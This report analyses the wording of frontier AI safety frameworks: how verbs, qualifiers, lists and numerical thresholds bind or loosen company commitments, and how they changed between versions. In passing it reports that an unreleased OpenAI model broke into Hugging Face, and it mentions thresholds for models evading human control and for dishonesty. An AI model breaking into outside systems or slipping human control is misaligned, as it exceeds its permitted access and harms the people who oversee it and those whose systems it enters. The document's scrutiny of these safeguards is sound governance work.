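# Hedged, conditional and discretionary wording in frontier AI safety frameworks

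## What a safety framework is and the parts of a commitment

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Companies give these documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The risks they cover overlap heavily. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of human control over AI systems. The frameworks focus on very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses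 "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a figure, and gives existential threats as an example.

A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that the company does or will do something, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Companies first made these commitments voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

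### Origins and the Seoul Commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed on December 18 with a beta version of its own framework. It described the framework as "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023), a phrase Anthropic still uses for its policy. Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt a framework on May 17, 2024.

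Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, the signatories promise to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, state what they will do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In the sixth, on internal accountability, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. The last two cover openness towards governments and the public.

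Not every company that signed the commitments in Seoul has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. The signatories IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are not among them. The twelve frameworks also differ in content. All of them describe safeguards for deployed models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

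The table gives the latest known versions at seven companies as of early December 2026.

| Company | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 8, 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
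| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |

The last three entries are the least certain, since any of those companies may have revised its framework during 2026, and such revisions are common. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, still listed as current on a web page updated on December 2, was the company's fifth version of the year (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions in under two years. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a renamed one, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

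OpenAI's entry is the oldest with a date, and it will probably be replaced, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made the decision after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's top threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI seems not to have published a successor by early December. It also has a Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026, that deals with legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

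### Thresholds, safeguards and if-then commitments

Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment, a promise that the company will respond in a stated way if a model proves able to do something dangerous. The "if" is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or another response. A safeguard is a measure against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or tighter security around the files that contain the model. Many companies write "mitigation" instead of "safeguard".

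The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two kinds of threshold that apply in sequence. A capability threshold concerns what the model could enable if the company released it without added safeguards. Once a model has crossed it, a second threshold applies to the risk that remains after the company has added safeguards. The company can test for the capability, but deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes a broader judgment. According to the Forum, that judgment combines the test results with the expected effect of the safeguards and the resilience of society. The Forum argues that this arrangement suits dangers that do not exist yet, because a company need not pay for safeguards years too early but has a fixed point at which it can no longer delay them.

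In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

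OpenAI first used this clause in August 2026, when it paused work on Astra because it suspected that the model might qualify. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did. An if-then commitment can therefore affect what a company does. But the clause defines when work must stop much more precisely than when it may resume. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified a standard, which OpenAI writes itself. A standard on paper would not be enough, however, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

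### The Seoul sentence, part by part

The firmest sentence in the Seoul Commitments is an if-then commitment. In extreme cases, where the safeguards needed to hold a model's risks under the thresholds "cannot be applied", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Like most commitments, this one has six parts: an actor, a verb, an action, a trigger that calls for the action, a standard for judging whether the trigger has occurred, and a consequence if the company fails to act. Loose wording in any one part can undo the commitment, even if the other five are strict.

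The actor is the organisation. Signatories have to assign roles and responsibilities, but no particular person or board has to make this decision, so each company chooses who does. The verb, "commit not to", leaves almost no room for discretion. It is much stronger than the opening of the same paragraph, where companies promise to set out the processes they "intend to follow".

The action looks just as firm, because "at all" rules out a limited release, but the Seoul text doesn't define "develop" or "deploy". If a company stops training a dangerous model but keeps using it in its own research, it has arguably stopped developing the model, and if deployment means release to customers, it hasn't deployed it either. Unlike the Seoul text, OpenAI's framework closes part of this gap by requiring safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber capability, the level below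 Critical.

The trigger is looser than it first appears, because safeguards that "cannot be applied" are different from safeguards that nobody has applied yet. A company with an unsafe model and a plausible plan for fixing it could argue that the extreme case had not arrived. The sentence before the trigger closes this gap somewhat, by calling for processes under which companies go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". But that condition depends on the company's assessment, so a company that honestly misjudges the risks can release a dangerous model without breaking its commitment.

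Most of the signatory's discretion is in the standard, because each company sets its own thresholds. It decides at what point a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable", with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". A company that sets high thresholds will find the promise easier to keep than one that sets low thresholds, even though the wording of the promise is the same for both. A footnote adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so.

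The Seoul text specifies no consequence. A signatory that deployed such a model would face no penalty or inspection under it, though its reputation might suffer if others found out.

Other exceptions are out in the open:

- **Change.** Companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", because the science is evolving. In return they owe the public an update with reasons.
- **Timing.** Companies assess risks before deployment without qualification, but before and during training only "as appropriate".
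- **Secrecy.** A company may withhold information where publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Presumably the company does the weighing.
- **Outsiders.** Companies explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models. A company could satisfy this by explaining that nobody does.
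- **Scope.** The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, a dangerous model drops out once competitors overtake it.

The main dispute about frameworks is how to interpret this leeway. Some critics see it as positioning that earns a company credit for a safety promise while leaving it free to do what it would have done anyway. Others make a narrower complaint about the texts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, finds that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest version, welcomes several changes but objects that the company "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Defenders reply that more exact wording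 would imply knowledge nobody has. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from past component failures, whereas risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the available numbers often come from consulting experts. Anthropic likewise writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. This seems a fair defence of vague thresholds, but a much weaker defence of an exception for commercial information or of leaving the decision-maker unnamed, since companies could address both without better science.

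### Strength, specificity and verifiability

Complaints that a framework is "vague" or "toothless" often conflate three properties of its commitments. Strength is how firmly the company binds itself. Specificity is how far the text fixes in advance who does what, when and to what standard. Verifiability is how far an outsider could establish whether the company kept its word. A commitment can rate high on one of these and low on the others.

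The strength of a commitment is the easiest part to see because it depends mostly on the verb. It can differ between two descriptions of the same policy. On its website, Google DeepMind describes its framework as protocols that "ensure" its most advanced models remain reliable, while the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) itself describes a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks".

A commitment can be strong without being specific. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy models with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The commitment not to deploy before then is firm, but whether OpenAI has kept it depends on what counts as "sufficiently", and two reasonable people could disagree about that after looking at the same model and safeguards.

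A goal can also be deliberately weak but quite specific, as some are in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish this set of goals for its safety work, which the company describes as "not hard commitments" but as public goals that it will grade itself against. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It is clear what finishing that report would mean, but because the report is internal, outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's word that it exists and is as comprehensive as the goal required.

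Even a strong and specific commitment can be hard to check from outside. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between rounds of model evaluations. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its most recent round had finished three days late. This was a clear miss because the policy specified an interval instead of promising to test "regularly". But outsiders would probably not have learned of the delay if Anthropic had not published it. The company responded by clarifying how it defined the interval and extending it to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes testing worse.

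## Verbs and qualifying phrases

### The obligation ladder

Comparing the strength of commitments requires ranking the verbs that companies use. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, ranks them on a four-rung obligation ladder to measure how frameworks change between versions. The ladder follows the legal distinction between mandatory wording, which creates a duty, and permissive wording, which leaves an option open.

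The table places one sentence from each of five companies on the ladder. Zhu quotes the Microsoft and Anthropic sentences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, quotes the Google DeepMind sentence. The other two come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework and the framework xAI adopted in August 2025 (xAI, 2025).

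| Verbs on the rung | Sentence | Company |
|---|---|---|
| must, will, commit to, present-tense practice | Systems with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment | OpenAI, 2025 |
| (same rung) | "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" about improving the framework | Microsoft, 2026 |
| intend to, aim to, expect to | "We expect this to include independent validation of threat modeling" (on security audits) | Anthropic, 2025 |
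| may, could, consider | "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" | xAI, 2025 |
| recommend, encourage | "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended" | Google DeepMind, 2025 |

A company that uses one of the most binding verbs breaks its commitment if it doesn't do what it wrote. Microsoft would break its commitment if it went a year without the discussion it describes, though probably only Microsoft would know.

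A company uses "expect", "aim" or "intend" to state a purpose. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Its Astra model seems to have reached that level before a new version of the framework appeared. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

The word "may" often describes something the company could do anyway. xAI doesn't need its framework's permission to call the police, so saying that it may do so mainly tells readers that the company has considered it.

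In the weakest wording, the company recommends an action without saying that it will take it. Google DeepMind's sentence about models that could help a thief build still more powerful ones, for example, does not specify who should strengthen the security. Such wording became more important in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Zhu counts commitments that were moved into a section of recommendations together with those that were weakened or removed.

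The least obvious rule gives a present-tense description of a practice the same rank as "must". Zhu reasons that companies use the present tense in policy documents to state standing commitments. That seems right for OpenAI's statement that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has dealt with the risks. Few people would read that as only a report of past behaviour.

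The rule is less convincing for claims about the present. xAI (2025) wrote in a February 2025 draft framework that it intended to implement security standards sufficient to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its model. By August, it wrote that it "has implemented" them, which moves the sentence to the top rung. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* rejects the claim as not credible because xAI offered no justification. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures because xAI had described none.

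Later versions filled part of that gap. In December 2025, xAI (2025) named some security practices, including encrypting the model files and restricting access by employee role. In June 2026, xAI (2026) added a US government security standard and outside evaluations, and promised to maintain a document identifying the attackers it designs against, including state-sponsored ones. But it also dropped the claim that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated thief.

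The ladder ranks only the verb, but a commitment can weaken while its verb stays the same. Microsoft's earlier promise to hold its discussion every six months also used "will". Zhu considered measuring only verbs but rejected the idea because most of the important changes in the frameworks affect something else, such as a commitment's scope or who carries it out.

### How verbs changed between versions

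xAI's emergency procedure is the clearest case of weakening verbs. xAI's February 2025 draft set out what the company "would" do if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. It would "immediately notify" law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, temporarily shut the system down if running it made a catastrophe more likely, and afterwards review what had gone wrong. In August xAI changed "would" to "may" in every step. It also deleted "immediately" and put a new condition before the call to law enforcement: "If we determine it is warranted".

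"Would" does not appear on Zhu's ladder. In the February draft, xAI said it "would take steps to stop or prevent that event", which committed it to doing something. This commitment was weaker than it looks, because the draft applied only to future models and introduced the steps with "including potentially", so xAI did not quite promise any particular one. In August the wording became "may take steps such as the following". xAI would almost certainly act if it saw a catastrophe coming, but the August framework does not commit it to any response.

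xAI dropped a promise about external testing in the same revision. In February it wrote that it "will" have internal and external red teams test the model's safeguards by attacking them to find weaknesses. In August it still described work on resisting such attacks but no longer promised any external testing. Stelling and colleagues contrast the lost promise with an August statement that xAI "may also provide" external red teams with unredacted versions of its publications. That statement didn't really replace the promise, because the February draft already had a similar one, also with "may".

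Other verbs became firmer. In February xAI wrote that it intended to use public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In August it wrote that it "utilizes" them. It also changed a list of safeguards that it "may potentially utilize" to a list that it continues "to design and deploy". Zhu counts seventeen commitments weakened in this revision, ten strengthened and seven added. Broadly, xAI's wording became firmer about work it was already doing itself and looser about emergencies and outsiders.

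A weaker verb can make a policy stricter when it applies to an exception. The February draft said that xAI "will allow" its Grok models to answer some dangerous requests from vetted users, such as safety auditors. The August version says that xAI "may selectively allow" this, so these users can no longer count on an answer. It is unclear whether the policy became more cautious overall, because xAI also added large business customers to its examples of trusted users.

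The June 2026 version restored some duties. xAI "will investigate" critical incidents, and it "will provide" authorities with a copy of its incident report when the law requires one. The framework still uses "may" for cutting off accounts, shutting down a system and reviewing an incident afterwards. The procedure no longer includes the sentence about notifying law enforcement, so it commits xAI to report only what the law requires.

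Google DeepMind made a similar change to its wording on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework, both from 2025. In version 2.0, the safety case "will be updated" through red-team attacks and changes to the company's threat models (its accounts of how harm could occur). In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which means tracking how the model behaves and how people use it after release. The change removes a promise to keep the safety case current, and a safety case can go out of date when attackers find a new technique.

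Even so, Google DeepMind scored 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, the highest of any company, and Stelling and colleagues cite the weakened sentence in its favour. Most competitors had written even less on the subject. The company's next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, was firmer on balance. Zhu counts ten strengthened commitments and six weakened ones.

### Qualifiers and who judges them

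A company can also loosen a commitment by adding a qualifying phrase. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". A month later, xAI wrote that it "applies" its risk management process, "as appropriate, throughout the entire model lifecycle". "Applies" is a firmer commitment than "may", but "as appropriate" still lets xAI choose when to do the work, as OpenAI can.

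A qualifier is a phrase, such as "as appropriate", that makes a commitment depend on a condition. Most qualifiers in the frameworks concern feasibility, appropriateness, necessity or availability. The company nearly always judges whether the condition was met, but qualifiers differ in whether an outsider could ever show that it was.

OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings on certain emerging risks with the public "where feasible". Most of the evidence about feasibility, such as staff time and the sensitivity of the results, is inside the company, but outsiders can still make comparisons. If a competitor with similar resources publishes such summaries, or OpenAI did so a year earlier, a claim that publication isn't feasible is hard to believe. Stelling and colleagues make the same argument for comparing frameworks in general, since one company's commitment to a measure is evidence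 against another's claim that the measure is impractical.

**Appropriateness.** The condition "as appropriate" is harder to contest because it doesn't refer to a fact that outsiders could check. In August and December 2025, xAI wrote that it continues to design and deploy "the following safeguards", and listed safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters. In June 2026 it added "as appropriate" to the sentence. If xAI now released a model without filters, it could say that filters were not appropriate for that model, and the framework has no standard for judging that claim. xAI could make such claims easier to contest by listing the factors that make a safeguard appropriate, even if it still weighed those factors itself.

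**Necessity.** Outsiders can hold a company to "if necessary" much more easily than to "if deemed necessary". xAI's June 2026 text promises that the company will, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". After an accident, outsiders could point to the damage and argue that action had plainly been necessary. Google DeepMind's "if deemed necessary", which applies to updates, largely rules out that argument because the condition depends on somebody's opinion. To show a breach, an outsider would have to prove that the responsible person thought an update necessary and didn't make one, and the wording doesn't identify that person. "If we determine it is warranted", in xAI's emergency procedure, has much the same effect, though it does make clear that xAI decides.

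Companies can also cite necessity to excuse exceptions to their commitments. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases, but it may redact or summarise them "where necessary", for instance to protect intellectual property. Readers cannot judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what OpenAI withheld.

When a commitment depends on availability, people outside the company may know whether the condition holds. OpenAI promises to have outsiders evaluate its safeguards "if high quality third-party testing is available", and a testing organisation could announce that it had been free and willing. But OpenAI judges which testing is of high quality. An earlier condition in the same sentence matters more, because the promise applies only "If we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing", whoever is available. OpenAI's promise to have outsiders evaluate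 what its models can do has the same structure, and applies only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI's 2023 framework had much firmer wording on outside review, with a promise that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because, by its account, OpenAI had ignored the old promise. This counts in favour of the qualifiers, since the firmer wording would have misled anyone who relied on it.

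The company is not always the final judge of whether a condition is met. xAI promises to hand over incident reports "when reportable under applicable laws and regulations". xAI first decides whether the law requires a report, but a regulator or court could overrule it.

Even when the company judges whether a condition is met, an auditor with access to its records could check that judgment. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside audits can provide accountability where public commitments are loose. OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards. Such records would let an auditor see whether anyone had considered outside testing and why they had decided against it, but the public would still have to rely on the auditor's report.

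### Firm verbs that bind little

A firm verb commits a company only to the action that follows it, and OpenAI's "must" is followed by the vague phrase "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right goal for a model at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify what models with High capability need in particular.

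The standard has some content. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to choosing a measure of how well it works and "an efficacy threshold". The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned release. But OpenAI sets these thresholds separately for each release, in an internal report, so outsiders can't know in advance what a safeguard will have to achieve.

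Anthropic's first two policies show that a commitment can become less definite while its verb stays on the top rung. In 2023 the company wrote "we commit to pause" the development of larger models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In 2024 it wrote that if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately, it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This is less definite than a pause because Anthropic decides which levels are acceptable. Zhu treats the change as a leading example of weakening, although version 2.2 of the policy still promised to pause training in some cases where security lagged behind.

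A company can make a vague word precise by defining it. In its February 2025 draft, xAI called safeguards adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". This would have given "adequate" a fixed meaning if the thresholds had been actual numbers rather than placeholders, and if xAI had not allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark.

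A promise to develop a safeguard later is also a firm but undemanding commitment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to "develop plans" to audit its security programme under its stricter security standard. Writing the plans would have met that requirement. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches" to models that might reason their way around human control. It would keep this commitment by doing the research, even if no safeguard resulted.

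Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may be pragmatic, since nobody yet knows which measures will work, but they object that outsiders cannot tell how well prepared a company is until the danger has arrived. How much this matters depends on what the company can do in the meantime. OpenAI must halt development of Critical models until it has specified the safeguards, so any delay prolongs the halt. Delay had no such consequence for xAI, which wrote in August 2025 that it planned to add thresholds based on further benchmarks and repeated the sentence unchanged in December. In June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced its existing numerical limit on dishonesty with a general test of whether risks are acceptable.

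A deadline makes a promise of later work much easier to check. The February 2025 draft also included one, since xAI planned to publish an updated version "within three months". The update appeared on August 20, six months after the draft, so readers could tell that xAI had missed its target.

### Lists and lost detail

Companies can also loosen a commitment by deleting the details that gave it content. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed what its monitoring after release should draw on:

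- incidents of misuse or attempted misuse
- results from continued testing of the safeguards
- statistics about the company's monitoring and escalation processes
- updated threat models

In version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues found only the words "post-market monitoring". The company may still collect all four kinds of evidence, but it could stop collecting any of them without contradicting its framework. The omission matters more because updates to safety cases now depend on what this monitoring finds.

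How much a deleted item matters depends partly on the words that introduce the list. Suppose a company promises to test for dangerous capabilities, "including" the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It must test for that ability, and it may have to test for others, because lawyers presume that such a list is incomplete. If it had written "for example" instead, cyberattacks would only be an illustration, and the company could arguably drop them and still keep the promise. Zhu therefore counts the loss of an item after "including" as a material change and usually ignores the loss of one after "for example", "such as" or "e.g."

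By this rule, xAI's emergency procedure became looser in a second way in August 2025, when xAI changed "including potentially the following steps" to "steps such as the following". However, "potentially" had already removed much of the guarantee that "including" normally provides.

Applying the rule takes judgement. Google DeepMind once described a threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with earlier rates, and later removed the figure. Zhu counts this deletion as a weakening, even though an "e.g." normally marks only an example. That seems right, because the figure was the only indication of what "substantially" meant. Meta changed an "i.e." to an "e.g." in its definition of a new kind of harm, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu judged this change immaterial.

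OpenAI lists both required practices and illustrative examples in one appendix. For the security of models with High capability, it writes "We will require the following practices", which include multi-factor authentication and regular third-party audits. For safeguards against misuse, it gives examples and says that readers should not take them as "a definitive checklist". A similar difference appears across the industry. The best score that Stelling and colleagues gave any company was 74% for security measures and 40% for safeguards against misuse. They suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols, whereas people designing safeguards for AI models have little precedent to draw on.

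## Thresholds in words and in numbers

An if-then commitment binds a company only once a model crosses the threshold, so an unclear threshold weakens every commitment that depends on it, even one with a firm verb and no qualifiers.

### What outsiders need to check a threshold

Suppose two outsiders with the same information want to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. They need four things from the framework:

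- **A defined capability.** The text has to specify what the model can do, who is using it, and what they could have done without it. The same advice might transform a novice's chances of building a weapon and add nothing to an expert's.
- **A test.** Both outsiders need to accept the same procedure as evidence of the capability.
- **A pass mark.** They need to know which result counts as crossing.
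- **A date for testing.** Without one, a company can stay below a threshold by not looking.

Anthropic carefully defines the capability in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes suggest what most of the vague terms might mean. The team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" might be hundreds. The weapon might do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline for comparison might be a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

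But Anthropic doesn't name a test or a pass mark for this threshold, so outsiders could disagree about whether high scores on written virology questions are enough or a laboratory trial is needed. Anthropic is clearer about when it must report. It must publish a report on its models' risks, including evaluation results, every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

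Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research is vaguer from the start. A model reaches it once people have used the model to speed up AI development and progress is therefore "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This describes an effect rather than a capability, and only the word "substantially" indicates how large the effect must be. The company may use its own experience of accelerating research as evidence, as well as tests of the model, because it thinks other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into this acceleration than it does. That seems sensible, but it leaves most of the evidence inside the company.

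The firmest deadline for testing is the first external release of a new frontier model, while earlier checks happen "as appropriate". This timing suits the risk of customer misuse better than the risk of accelerated AI research, because the acceleration would happen inside the company, possibly months before any release.

### Numbers that disappeared

Some thresholds used to be more exact. Zhu traced 69 material changes to commitments about when to test and what result counts as crossing a threshold, and found that companies repeatedly removed figures from these commitments. The table shows five cases from three companies.

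| Company | Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Progress speeds up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | Attackers' costs fall by "an order of magnitude or more" | Enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| xAI | Dishonesty | A rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK test | Risks that xAI determines to be acceptable |
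| xAI | Biology and chemistry | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Risks that xAI determines to be acceptable |
| Anthropic | When to test | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Reports every three to six months, plus analyses of "significantly more capable" models |

Google DeepMind removed both of its figures in version 3.0. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in that version to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. This was a fair description of the change to one threshold. Version 2.0 had a higher level for a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost". Version 3.0 refers instead to the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", which makes it clearer whose work the model has to replace.

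Besides removing the figure from the acceleration threshold, Google DeepMind changed the baseline for progress from the years 2020 to 2024 to "historical rates". The new baseline could include any faster progress since then, and each fast year it includes makes the next one stand out less. The company also changed "Can or has been used" to "Has been used". On a literal reading, a model that could speed up research no longer reaches the threshold until somebody has used it that way.

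The change to the cyber threshold is harder to judge. The older wording concerned the cost of a high-impact attack relative to its cost with 2024 tools, and a researcher could at least try to estimate that. The newer wording concerns expected harm, which combines the size of the harm with its probability. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the number of attackers and their targets' defenses as well as on the model.

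xAI had both of its limits in xAI's August 2025 framework and kept them in December. Since June 2026, xAI has instead reviewed "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and added a safety margin, without stating the tiers or the size of the margin. In one respect the new test is stricter. It applies to development as well as release, whereas the numerical limits covered only deployment.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it. Unlike a fixed schedule, this trigger made testing happen earlier when development sped up. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer contains it. The October 2024 revision also dropped a sixfold safety buffer from the company's testing method, because Anthropic considered the science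 of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

Even a clear trigger may be arbitrary. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to a similar rule in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The essay gives their own views and is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They point out that nobody knows how often a company needs to test, so a 1.5-fold increase might unlock a dangerous ability without triggering a test. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it seems to support lowering the threshold more than removing it.

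### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic made its threshold for automated AI research more exact. Under version 3.4, it considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". It defines a competitive cost as within a factor of five, and dramatic acceleration requires at least double the normal rate of progress.

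Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together produce a 3 × 3 = 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would produce a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so the rate has doubled when a single year brings roughly an 81-fold increase.

The example is useful because "double" could also naturally mean an 18-fold increase, which is twice a ninefold one. In Anthropic's sense, an 18-fold increase in a year is only about 1.3 times the normal rate, and a 40-fold increase is about 1.7 times. Google DeepMind never specified which sense its old "2x" had, so two outsiders could have agreed on every fact about a year's progress and still disagreed about whether the rate of progress had doubled.

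The threshold sets an exact multiple, but most of the inputs are estimates. Progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" has to be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and nobody can observe that rate directly. It also has to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The policy does not name a measure for these capabilities.

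Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. An outsider with good public data could dispute the size of a speed-up, but would find it much harder to dispute Anthropic's account of the cause.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. Because this rule is explicit, critics can reasonably argue against it on the grounds that a company in that position would already depend heavily on AI for its research.

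### Risk tolerance

Capability thresholds do not specify a company's risk tolerance, which is how much danger it may accept once its safeguards are in place. A full statement of risk tolerance would include a size of harm, a probability and a time period. For example, a company might accept a chance of less than one in 100,000 per year of an accident that kills more than a thousand people.

The word "severe" describes the size of a harm, not its probability. OpenAI makes the size clear by defining severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a one in ten chance of such harm and a one in a million chance are both risks of severe harm. In August 2025, xAI set a lower threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. It focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of harm on that scale, though "non-trivial" rules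 out very little.

"Acceptable" is even less informative, because it only expresses a verdict. Google DeepMind considers its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It lists factors it may weigh, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and what other companies' models can already do. It does not say how much risk would make it refuse a release, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

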